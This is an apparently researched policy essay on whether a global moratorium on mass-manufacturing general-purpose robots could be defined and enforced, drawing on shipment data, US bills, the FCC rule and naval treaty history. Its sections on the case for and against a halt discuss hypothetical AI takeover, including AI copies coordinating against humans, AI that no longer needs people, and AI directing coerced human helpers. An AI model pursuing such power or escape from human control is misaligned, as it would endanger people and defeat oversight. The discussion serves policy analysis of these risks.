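# Could a global moratorium on mass-manufacturing general-purpose robots be enforced?

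## What a robot moratorium would stop, and the case for and against one

A general-purpose robot is a machine that moves about, handles objects and takes on many different tasks when its operators change its software. Humanoids, which have two arms and usually two legs, are the best-known kind. A global moratorium on mass-manufacturing these robots would be an agreement among states to stop factories from making them in large numbers, or to hold output under a low ceiling, for a fixed time or until the parties have met stated conditions. The idea is part of the debate about advanced AI because AI systems could use these robots to do most physical work without people.

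Most robots at work today are not general-purpose, so a moratorium on general-purpose robots would not cover them. A typical industrial arm stands on a fixed base, often behind a fence, and repeats the weld or lift that an engineer programmed. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, distinguish embodied AI from many classical industrial machines by its autonomy and reasoning. The systems they call embodied AI perceive their surroundings, learn from them and act.

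Governments also already restrict robots without limiting production. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) explained that the United States now generally refuses new foreign-made advanced robots the authorization needed for import or sale, but a Chinese factory that loses the American market can keep building for other markets. Under China's export controls, exporters need a licence from 29 December 2026 to ship certain legged robots, joints and software abroad, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, which also reports that China's industry ministry expects record domestic output.

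A ban on armed robots would restrict machines according to their purpose. The United Nations and the Red Cross renewed their call for limits on autonomous weapons in August 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance*, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to stop making warehouse humanoids. A pause in AI training would stop developers from producing more capable models while robot factories kept running, which is roughly the reverse of a robot moratorium.

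No government or major institution appears to have proposed a global halt to the manufacture of general-purpose robots. The nearest precedent concerns weapons. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human-rights expert, urged states to adopt national moratoria "on the production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of robots that could kill on their own, as the Associated Press reported in *UN expert urges moratorium on 'killer robots'* (2013). His proposal covered production, but it applied only to lethal robots and called for national moratoria rather than a global one.

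People who worry about civilian robots have asked for less than a moratorium. Five Shanghai industry organisations recommended a global governance framework in their guidelines for humanoids, which OODA Loop's *China's Laws of Robotics* (2024) summarised. Perlo and colleagues want mandatory testing and certification. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory for the safety of "physical AI", want more safety research. Anyone arguing for a halt has to build the case from work done for other purposes.

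### The size of the industry

Humanoids are the general-purpose robots with the best-documented sales, though the counts differ. The research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments in 2025 at roughly 13,000 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, estimated about 19,100 for the first half of 2026. It attributed more than 97% of those to Chinese vendors and expected the year's total to approach 60,000.

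Counterpoint Research (2026) has newer figures, and had already counted more humanoid robots for the same half-year than Smart Analytics Global did. *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the firm's total for that year. By early December 2026, the firm had counted more than 38,000 for the first nine months of the year, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

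Other counts are higher. CGTN (2026) and City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reported totals from the research firm IDC. The highest figures come from China. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reported an industry committee's half-year figure, and China Daily's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026) reported a ministry official's forecast.

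| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 | All of 2026 (forecast) | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | about 13,000 | – | – | Ngo |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | about 19,100 | near 60,000 | TechRepublic |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 installed | over 22,000 | over 50,000 | Counterpoint Research for 2025, Counterpoint Research for 2026 |
| IDC | about 18,000 | nearly 25,000 | – | CGTN, City News Service |
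| Chinese industry committee (China only) | – | over 40,000 | – | Tao and Zhang |
| Chinese industry ministry (China only, output) | – | over 40,000 | over 100,000 | Global Times, China Daily |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Unitree, the second-largest maker, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215, according to the listing prospectus cited in China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Morgan Stanley's forecasts cover only external sales and leave out prototypes, trial units and robots that makers keep for their own use, as the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) noted. But differences of this size are too small to explain the gap between 40,000 machines from one country and 19,100 to 25,000 worldwide, and the Chinese committee did not disclose how it counted. The robotics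 federation has only now begun a dedicated count of humanoids, using its own definition, as IFR announced. Negotiators who wanted to cap the number of units would first have to agree on a counting rule, since today's figures for the same six months differ by a factor of two.

The research firms agree much more closely on market concentration. Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global both estimated that Shanghai-based AGIBOT had a little over 40% of shipments in the first half of 2026 and that Unitree had 31%. AGIBOT's lead had narrowed by the third quarter, when it had 28.8%, Unitree 26.1% and UBTECH 19.8%. The top five makers together held 85%. Tesla and Figure AI, the best-known American makers, each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026). A moratorium that began now would therefore mostly stop production in China.

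A moratorium would also stop fairly little useful work, so the case for one has to rest on what later machines could do. Counterpoint assigned more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to entertainment, research and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Smart Analytics Global assigned more than 70% to "industrial and commercial" uses. The two firms may be classifying the same customers differently, since a robot rented out to dance at a shop opening could count as either commercial or entertainment. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only a few thousand did real work, according to Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China*.

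### The case for a halt

The argument starts from the fact that software can be copied much faster than machinery can be built. Once a developer has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, and an improvement to one copy can go out to all the others within hours. Every robot arm has to be built separately, which takes metal, motors, a factory and time. The number of copies matters even if the models are no cleverer than people. An essay on the blog Cold Takes argues that AI systems of human ability could come to outnumber humans and have more resources than them, and could have the advantage if they coordinated.

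The next claim is that the stock of robots limits what those copies can do without human workers. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, describes the extreme case, in which an AI population could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely with no humans at all. She thinks it plausible within five to ten years. Before that point, AI systems that killed everyone would soon stop running too, because nobody would be left to mine the quartz, make the chips and repair the power stations.

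According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, he expects superintelligent systems to be limited at some point by their inability to affect the physical world directly. They would then pour resources into robotics, and car factories would be converted, as they were in wartime, to create a robot economy within months.

If both claims hold, keeping the number of robots down lengthens the period in which AI systems depend on people. Governments and developers could use that period to test models, write rules or change course. Alt and colleagues give a reason to act before the machines are in place. Shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may mean physical visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Once a sector has rebuilt its spaces around machines, people also lose the practical knowledge they would need to take the work back. Alt and colleagues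 also warn that automating an army would greatly reduce the number of soldiers who must go along with a coup.

AI software would keep improving during a robot moratorium. When the moratorium ended, or when somebody broke it, better models would be available for the first robots built, and the transition could then go faster than it would have without a moratorium. A moratorium therefore helps only if the benefit of the delay to safety work outweighs the harm from this faster transition.

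### How many bodies, and are bodies the bottleneck?

Cotra debated the second step with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he leaves a 10 to 20% chance that it never comes.

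Cotra and Lee are closer on the number of bodies than on the dates. Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies doing physical work, and she finds it plausible that only a few thousand of those could be human. She guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. Lee doubts that the human share could fall so low, because even though robots may do 99% of a task, the remaining 1% is spread across the whole economy. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be at that mine. He could not say whether the total was millions of people or hundreds of millions.

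Neither figure is based on a study. Cotra says she wants a detailed map of which steps in AI production people still perform, and nobody in the conversation could point to one. Still, even one million humanoids would be more than eighteen times the roughly 54,000 that Counterpoint counted for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026.

They disagree more sharply about why today's humanoids are not very useful. Cotra leans toward seeing the brains as the bigger problem, as she believes they were with self-driving cars. Lee blames the bodies. No current machine matches the human hand's many touch sensors and fine control, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days. He points to Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to be everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier and still are not,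 although he doesn't think they needed any major technical breakthrough. He estimates that getting from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines would take another ten to twenty years.

The case for a moratorium depends heavily on the answer. If Cotra is right, every humanoid now dancing in a theme park could become a worker with a software update, so a halt has to come before the stock builds up. If Lee is right, the machines that factories are making will never be good enough, and stopping production gains little because the important progress is happening in laboratories that work on hands and joints. Supporters of a halt can still take some comfort from Lee's view, because robots that wear out quickly need constant replacement. A moratorium that also covered spare parts would therefore shrink an existing fleet without anyone having to seize it.

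### The case against

A moratorium would stop robots from doing work that people need. Alt and colleagues, despite their worries, write that the supply and cost of human labour limit what a society can build, and that capable robots could lower the price of houses, medicines and food as sharply as AI has lowered the price of software. Perlo and colleagues expect robots to fill farm and factory jobs as working-age populations decline. The Chinese government sees robotics as an important way to address the country's shrinking workforce, according to a Financial Times report relayed by УНІАН's *Я просто машина*. Robots could also help older and disabled people live more independently.

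Dangerous work is the most sympathetic argument for robots, but their supporters tend to overstate it. Wang Weiming, chief engineer of China's industry ministry, told a press conference in July 2026 that robots were gradually replacing people in hot, toxic, high-altitude and high-risk jobs, as 千龙网's *我国人形机器人整机产品超全球半数* (2026) reported. His examples were inspection robots in mines and high-voltage tunnels and industrial robots on car-welding lines. Machines that do one kind of job would mostly remain legal under a moratorium on general-purpose robots. Help in the home is some way off in any case, since Smart Analytics Global does not expect household humanoids to reach a meaningful mass market within five years. A short halt would therefore sacrifice much less than the technology's full potential benefits, and each further year would sacrifice more.

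A more basic objection is that AI may become dangerous before robots can replace people, and a limit on robot production wouldn't prevent that. Cotra herself calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone". She expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy, such as the point at which an AI population could keep going with help from a few thousand people. At that stage, a small number of coerced or willing helpers might be enough for a takeover. Lee accepts that AI systems could in theory run a society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He hopes nobody would put up with it.

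AI systems could also gain physical power without general-purpose robots. Lee expects cheap specialised machines, each with a person alongside, to take over most physical work long before humanoids do. Cotra thinks very capable AI might skip the robot stage by developing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she is unwilling to give that path a very low probability. If she is right, even a complete halt to robot manufacturing could fail to keep AI systems dependent on people.

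## Defining a general-purpose robot in a treaty

A halt to production needs a legal definition of the product. The definition must cover the machines that could take over physical work from people, exclude ordinary automation, and rely on features that an inspector can check. These requirements conflict because software largely determines whether a robot is general-purpose, while an inspector in a factory sees hardware. In arms control, this is a problem of distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell the prohibited product from the permitted one.

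Engineering standards do not provide a ready definition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. Its closest term to "general-purpose" is "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", which describes an ordinary factory arm. A treaty that used that phrase would stop the manufacture of factory arms, which a moratorium is meant to spare.

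### Shape, physical capability or use

The simplest definitions go by a robot's shape, such as its number of legs, which an inspector can count in seconds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026), a bill about robots from China and other "countries of concern", covers machines that move on the ground using "2 or 4 articulated limbs". The U.S. Senate's *ROBOT Act of 2025* (2025) covers humanoids with a head, torso, arms and legs, "or any configuration that resembles a human silhouette".

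Makers can replace legs with wheels almost as easily. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), a think tank's critique of these bills, notes that robots with two arms on a wheeled base are becoming more popular. These robots fall outside the House definition, and courts would have to decide whether they have a human silhouette. AGIBOT and Unitree, the two largest humanoid makers, both have such a model, so the firms that a moratorium would most need to stop could switch to wheels without designing anything new. The Senate bill also counts a robot as a humanoid only if it understands spoken or written commands, so a maker could take its robot out of the definition by removing the language software.

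Definitions based on physical capability are harder to dodge. The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, adopted one in July 2026 in *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, an "advanced robotic device" moves on the ground, operates at a distance from a human operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It also has a sensor, controlling software and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. The definition excludes road and rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms.

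That definition includes robots on wheels, but it also includes many robot vacuum cleaners. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reported a suggestion that this may have been unintentional. The law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) argues that consumer devices were intended targets, since the government's case rested partly on a flaw that exposed camera feeds and maps from thousands of household robots. Covering vacuum cleaners makes sense in a rule against spying but would be a mistake in a moratorium on machines that could replace human labour. For such a moratorium, the network test is also too narrow, because it would exclude a humanoid with no data connection, however much work it could do.

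The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) has a broader definition. It covers any mechanical device, including humanoids, that is "capable of locomotion, navigation, or movement on the ground" and operates at a distance from a human. The definition has no minimum weight and no list of excluded machines.

None of these texts includes a measure of how much a robot can lift or how well it can handle things. A moratorium's definition would probably start from what ISO calls a mobile manipulator, an arm on a base that can travel, and add minimums for payload and the number of powered joints. Inspectors can count joints and hang a test weight from an arm. Dexterity is a worse criterion because it may change with the control program even when the fingers stay the same. A threshold for onboard computing would miss robots whose software runs in a data centre. The FCC's definition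 avoids that gap by including software that runs remotely.

A definition based on use comes closest to the actual worry, but an inspector could check very little of it. A draft revision of ISO's robot vocabulary (ISO, 2025) sorts robots into industrial, service and medical types by "intended use", which in practice means whatever the maker declares. It gives little guidance on autonomy beyond "quality of decision-making and independence from human". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) proposes classifying a robot's body and its level of autonomy separately. This would make statutes clearer, but a software update can change a robot's level of autonomy after it leaves the factory. ISO also classifies a remotely operated arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. Under that rule, a company could sell humanoids as remote-controlled machines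 and send them the autonomous software later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. It bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their types and quantities fit those purposes. A state that claimed to need a hundred tonnes of nerve agent for research would reveal that it had another purpose. Checking types would work poorly for robots, because a humanoid that can stack shelves can also assemble motors, so inspectors would have to rely on checking quantities.

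### Five machines put to the test

The table applies five of these definitions to five machines. It leaves out the maker's nationality, which matters in the American texts but would not in a global moratorium.

| Machine | GUARD Act: two or four legs | ROBOT Act: human silhouette | FCC: ground movement, sensor, network | American Security Robotics Act: ground movement | ISO: mobile manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
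| Bipedal humanoid | caught | caught if it understands commands | caught if it has a data connection | caught | caught |
| Wheeled robot with two arms | escapes | unclear | caught | caught | caught |
| Warehouse arm on a motorised cart | escapes | escapes | caught | caught | caught |
| Self-driving lorry | escapes | escapes | escapes, as a road vehicle | caught by mistake | escapes |
| Kit of unassembled parts | probably escapes | probably escapes | single parts escape; full kit unclear | probably escapes | probably escapes |

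ISO's definition of a mobile manipulator gives the best results for the four finished machines, although whether the warehouse arm should be covered depends on details such as its hand and software. If the arm only ever moves bins, it is ordinary automation, and a moratorium shouldn't stop it. With a better hand and better software, the same arm and cart could do many other jobs. A payload threshold wouldn't separate the two versions, because both use the same arm and cart.

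The cart matters as well, because if workers push it by hand, the arm might count as a fixed industrial robot, which the FCC's definition excludes. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* warns that devices which are nominally fixed but can be repositioned may need careful analysis. A maker could also sell the arm and a motorised base as separate products and let the customer bolt them together. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a procurement clause in the House defence bill is stricter and exempts only industrial robots "permanently installed" in controlled manufacturing environments. A government can apply that test when it buys a robot, but an inspector at the factory that makes the robot can't, because it hasn't been installed yet.

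Drafters can add an exclusion to a definition that wrongly covers lorries, but the exclusion will have borderline cases too. Kerai (2026), in *FCC Covered List Expands to include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, explains that a "connected vehicle" is one manufactured primarily for public roads. A driverless mining truck that never leaves its pit would therefore fall outside an exclusion for connected vehicles and count as a robot, while a delivery van with a pair of robot arms might still be excluded.

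The most serious gap is robots made as kits of parts. Sidley notes that an actuator or a battery sold on its own falls outside the FCC's listing. This matters less for an import ban, because if too much of a robot's component cost is foreign, the robot can count as foreign even when it is assembled in the United States, and it then can't get the authorization it needs for sale. A production moratorium can't rely on blocking a later sale. If the treaty counts only finished robots, a company can make complete sets of parts in one country and have them assembled in hundreds of workshops elsewhere. International tariff rules already classify an unassembled article as if it were complete, and negotiators could copy that rule for full kits. It would not help with parts that are shipped separately and also used in other products.

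### What to count

Besides defining a general-purpose robot, a treaty would have to specify what it limits. It could cap the number of robots in existence, the number factories make each year, or the number they are able to make each year.

Under a cap on annual output, the fleet grows until as many robots wear out each year as factories build. Its size then equals annual output multiplied by average working life. At 50,000 robots a year, the fleet would level off at 150,000 if robots last three years and at 500,000 if they last ten. The cap would give makers a strong reason to build longer-lasting robots, but the fleet would pass one million only if the average robot worked for more than twenty years. A cap near today's output would therefore keep the fleet well below the millions of bodies that Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population would need.

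A cap on the number of robots in existence limits the danger more directly, but inspectors would have to find robots in homes, shops and warehouses across the world. Both caps also give makers a reason to build more capability into each robot, since a robot with four arms, or one that works twice as fast, still counts as one. Negotiators could count arms or total lifting capacity instead.

A cap on factory capacity would limit how quickly production could grow if the treaty broke down. A plant that could build 100,000 robots a year but builds 10,000 may comply with an output limit, yet its owner could increase production tenfold as soon as the treaty collapsed. But capacity is the hardest of the three to define. A plant can raise its capacity by adding a night shift, without installing anything, and a car factory might count as robot capacity if its owner could convert it within months.

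### Exemptions

Three of the four American texts in the table have exemptions for the government or for favoured purposes. The FCC's ban does not cover sales to the federal government, as Quartz's *FCC bans foreign humanoid robot imports* (2026) reported, and the Department of War can approve individual models or whole classes. The ROBOT Act allows waivers for national security and research. The American Security Robotics Act lets four departments, including Defense, buy otherwise forbidden robots for research, testing or counter-terrorism, or if the robots no longer exchange data with the foreign maker.

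A military exemption would weaken a global moratorium the most. A humanoid that carries crates for an army can also carry them in a factory, and an army that ordered 200,000 of them would keep the production lines open. A research exemption without a ceiling could cover much of today's market, since Counterpoint's figures show that most humanoids go to entertainment, research and data collection. Medical exemptions look safer because the machines are more specialised. The FCC's medical exemption covers surgical robots, prostheses and powered wheelchairs. But it relies on how the American regulator classifies medical devices, and under a treaty each state's regulator could classify a humanoid that lifts patients as a mobility aid.

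The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each state hold at most one tonne of the chemicals on its strictest list for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes combined. A robot treaty could likewise let each state keep a fixed number of exempt machines with registered serial numbers. Armies would probably want a larger number than other parties could accept.

### How navies built up to the limit

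The naval treaties between the world wars are the best record of how designers respond to a numerical limit. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their total battleship tonnage and stopped most new battleship construction for ten years, so the treaty was partly a production moratorium. It also limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. To make the figures comparable, the parties measured tonnage by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war but without its fuel and reserve boiler water.

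The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set no limit on total cruiser tonnage, but it limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Most existing cruisers were far smaller. Within a few years all five navies were building to the maximum, because none wanted cruisers weaker than its rivals were allowed to build.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the number of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan responded with the Mogami class, large cruisers that carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. The American Brooklyn class also had fifteen guns just under the limit. The Mogami's designers made sure the ships could later take 8-inch guns, which the navy installed after the treaties had lapsed. A robot maker could do much the same by selling a legal machine with a weak gripper and a standard wrist that accepts a better hand. Using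 ISO's definition of a manipulator in a treaty would make this easier, because the definition excludes whatever is attached to the wrist.

Minimum sizes also created loopholes. The Washington treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to displace less. The London treaty removed that minimum while the ship was still being built. But it did not limit warships under 600 tons, and Japan put so many weapons on small torpedo boats that one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934. The *Ryūjō* case suggests that a robot treaty would need a quick way to amend its definition, because makers can release a new model much faster than a navy can build a carrier.

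Neither treaty provided for inspectors. Governments told one another when they laid down a major ship and gave its displacement and main dimensions. A battleship took years to build, in one of a small number of known shipyards. Once it was afloat, foreign attachés could count its guns and estimate its size. Japan and Italy did cheat on weight, building several cruisers well over 10,000 tons. The British confirmed their suspicions about the Italian *Gorizia* when it put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. But a single overweight cruiser could not upset the naval balance.

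Robots, unlike battleships, are easier to inspect than to count. Anyone who buys one can measure its arms and test its grip, so a maker would struggle to hide an illegal design that it sold openly. Navies could count each other's battleships from the newspapers, but outsiders can't see how many robots there are, because thousands of humanoids fit inside a warehouse that looks like any other.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

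Negotiators have met a similar problem of definition in the UN-backed talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The main issue there is how much human judgment remains when a system picks and attacks a target. Like a robot's generality, that depends largely on software and on how people use the machine. States still disagree over definitions and over which military uses to restrict, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The Red Cross has suggested dividing autonomous weapons into two groups, banning those that are unpredictable or directly target people and restricting the rest.

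The convention's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* reported that Russia's procedural objections alone led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week. The 2021 review conference had ended in much the same way, and the Swiss delegation complained afterwards that some countries were abusing the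 consensus rule (Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*).

The history of the naval treaties suggests that talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than ten years because some governments do not want limits, rather than because the weapons are hard to define. The five powers at Washington wanted a limit, and they agreed on tonnage, gun calibres and a common way of weighing ships in under three months. Governments that do not want binding rules on autonomous weapons can treat every hard case as a reason for more discussion, and opponents of a robot moratorium could do the same with the warehouse arm on its cart.

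Leaving the consensus forum would help less with robots than it might with weapons. After the failure in 2021, campaigners suggested that willing states go ahead on their own and pressure the rest, an approach that had largely worked for anti-personnel mines. Chinese companies ship nearly all of the world's humanoids, so a moratorium without China would leave most production running.

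## Why companies and states want to keep building

China and the other countries that make robots would have to give something up to join a moratorium. How much depends first on what robots are worth to the companies that buy them. A company has reason to replace a worker with a robot if the robot does the same work for less money.

### What an hour of robot work costs

To compare the two, take what the robot costs in a year and divide it by the amount of human work it does in that year:

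cost per worker-hour = (price ÷ years of life + yearly upkeep) ÷ (hours run per year × speed relative to a person)

If someone has to watch the robot, their wage goes into the yearly cost as well.

A fully equipped Unitree G1 sells for about $70,000 in the United States, including tax, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Basic versions have sold for as little as $13,500 in China. The G1 is child-sized, and Figure AI, Boston Dynamics and Tesla publish no prices for their larger robots. The other inputs to a cost estimate have to be guesses, because no humanoid has worked continuously for several years and no maker has published long-run data on wear.

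Suppose a $70,000 robot lasts three years, costs 15% of its price to maintain each year, runs 4,000 hours a year in two daily shifts, and works half as fast as a person. It would cost about $33,800 a year, or $8.50 for each hour it runs. At half speed, it would cost about $17 to do what a person does in an hour. That is well below the $30 an hour that *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses as the cost of a human worker. Damon Binder is a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

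The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the starting case | Cost of one worker-hour |
|---|---|
| None | $17 |
| Price falls to $20,000 | $5 |
| Robot lasts one year | $40 |
| Upkeep is 50% of the price each year | $29 |
| Robot runs 1,250 hours a year | $54 |
| Robot works as fast as a person | $8 |
| Robot works a quarter as fast as a person | $34 |
| One $30-an-hour worker watches four robots | $32 |
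| One $30-an-hour worker watches two robots | $47 |

Several of these changes can make the robot a bad purchase, and cheaper hardware can make up for all of them except supervision. If robots work at half speed and one person watches every two of them, the company pays that person $30 for each hour of work the pair replaces, so it would save nothing even if the robots were free. Better software could raise the speed and remove the supervisor. An employer who pays workers $10 an hour would lose money on the robot even in the starting case, so the incentive to buy is weaker in most of the world than in the United States.

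Binder's own estimate is much more favourable. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and fully replaces a $30-an-hour worker, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. At half speed on two shifts, the same robot would take six months, not counting upkeep or supervision. Binder can reasonably leave out supervision because he is describing a future in which AI can already do every job that people do remotely, but buyers in 2026 have to include that cost.

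### How robots perform at work today

The best-documented humanoid job in the West was at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure AI reported that its robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours over eleven months, or about one part every 50 seconds. BMW has not disputed the figures. Figure AI also described daily ten-hour shifts, but 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts, so the robot was probably idle on many working days. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has worked eight-hour shifts at a car-parts factory since early 2025, and by late 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia.

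These robots did real work, but each repeated one narrow task. Interesting Engineering advises buyers to ask how long a robot runs between unplanned interventions and how much of a shift it completes without remote human help, and adds that companies don't like to volunteer either number. With both numbers, the calculation above could be settled.

Makers have also missed their production targets. Tesla planned to build 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. In July 2026 Tesla was still installing its first dedicated production lines and had not reported making any robots on them. Agility expected to ship "hundreds" of robots in 2025 but shipped about 150, according to Unitree's listing prospectus.

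However, sales in China have beaten expectations. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 humanoid shipments from 14,000 at the start of the year to 50,000 by June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*. Few of these robots replace workers, though. Industry bought only about 9% of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025.

Unitree makes money even though the average price of its humanoids fell from about 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 167,600 yuan (about $25,000) in 2025. Its gross margin rose to nearly 60% over the same period. A halt would therefore take away income that manufacturers already earn.

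Makers also expect costs to keep falling as output grows. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, a rate it takes from solar power. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would then bring a $100,000 robot down to roughly $10,000. The 20% is a middle value from a range of 5 to 40% across industries, and at 5% the same robot would still cost about $60,000. If costs do fall quickly with output, a company that stops alone will be left with higher costs than its competitors and may never catch up. An agreed halt would hurt it less, because its competitors would also stop gaining the production experience that lowers costs.

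### What governments support, and who would gain from a halt

Beijing has made embodied AI a priority for the next five years. It has directed local governments to subsidise land and offices for startups and ordered banks to lend on favourable terms, according to CNBC's account in Global Times. The industry ministry also wants Chinese suppliers to replace imported reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints.

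In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots, with more than 150 companies making very similar models. Bloomberg's *China Warns of Bubble Risks in Booming Humanoid Robots Arena* (2025) reported that the commission's spokeswoman, Li Chao, said the country must keep these robots from flooding the market and squeezing out real research. Goldman Sachs had recently warned that companies were adding capacity without actual orders, according to AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025).

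This was a complaint about duplication, and Bloomberg also reported that Beijing would speed up research on core technologies and support sites for training and testing robots. But officials who fear overcapacity might accept a production cap for economic reasons. Beijing made Chinese steelmakers close plants from 2016, after years of overbuilding. AGIBOT and Unitree might welcome a cap that gave quotas to existing makers, because it would keep out new competitors and hold prices up.

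The clearest American support for domestic makers is the import restrictions already described, which reserve much of the home market for companies such as Tesla and Figure AI. Those companies would lose that benefit if they also had to stop production. Nvidia, another American company, would lose some sales if China halted production, because Chinese makers build robots around its chips and software.

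Organised workers have the most direct interest in restraint. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea said that no humanoid should enter the company's plants without an agreement between the union and management. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which has promised all of its 2026 output to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have a contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports. These unions bargain over their own workplaces, and neither has asked for an end to robot manufacturing. If a union keeps robots out, the employer can still use them at sites where the union has no members.

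Countries that compete through low wages would also gain from a halt, since cheap robots would remove their advantage. Citizens in general might gain too, according to Binder, because governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some hold over their rulers that full automation would weaken. But that benefit is spread thinly over a whole population, while each robot maker knows how much a halt would cost it.

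### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

A government may care less about replacing paid workers than about how fast an economy could grow once robots build robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this growth an industrial explosion and divide it into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers through cameras, microphones and detailed instructions. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains would raise output about tenfold. This stage needs no new robots, so a moratorium would not prevent it. A state that observed a moratorium would therefore give up less, because it could still have much of the early growth.

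In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and factories full of them make more robots and more factories. In the third stage, very small machines build things at the atomic scale. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the machine population could eventually double in days or weeks, based on the fact that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison shows that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly, but it gives no reason to think engineers could design a machine that does so and also builds power stations.

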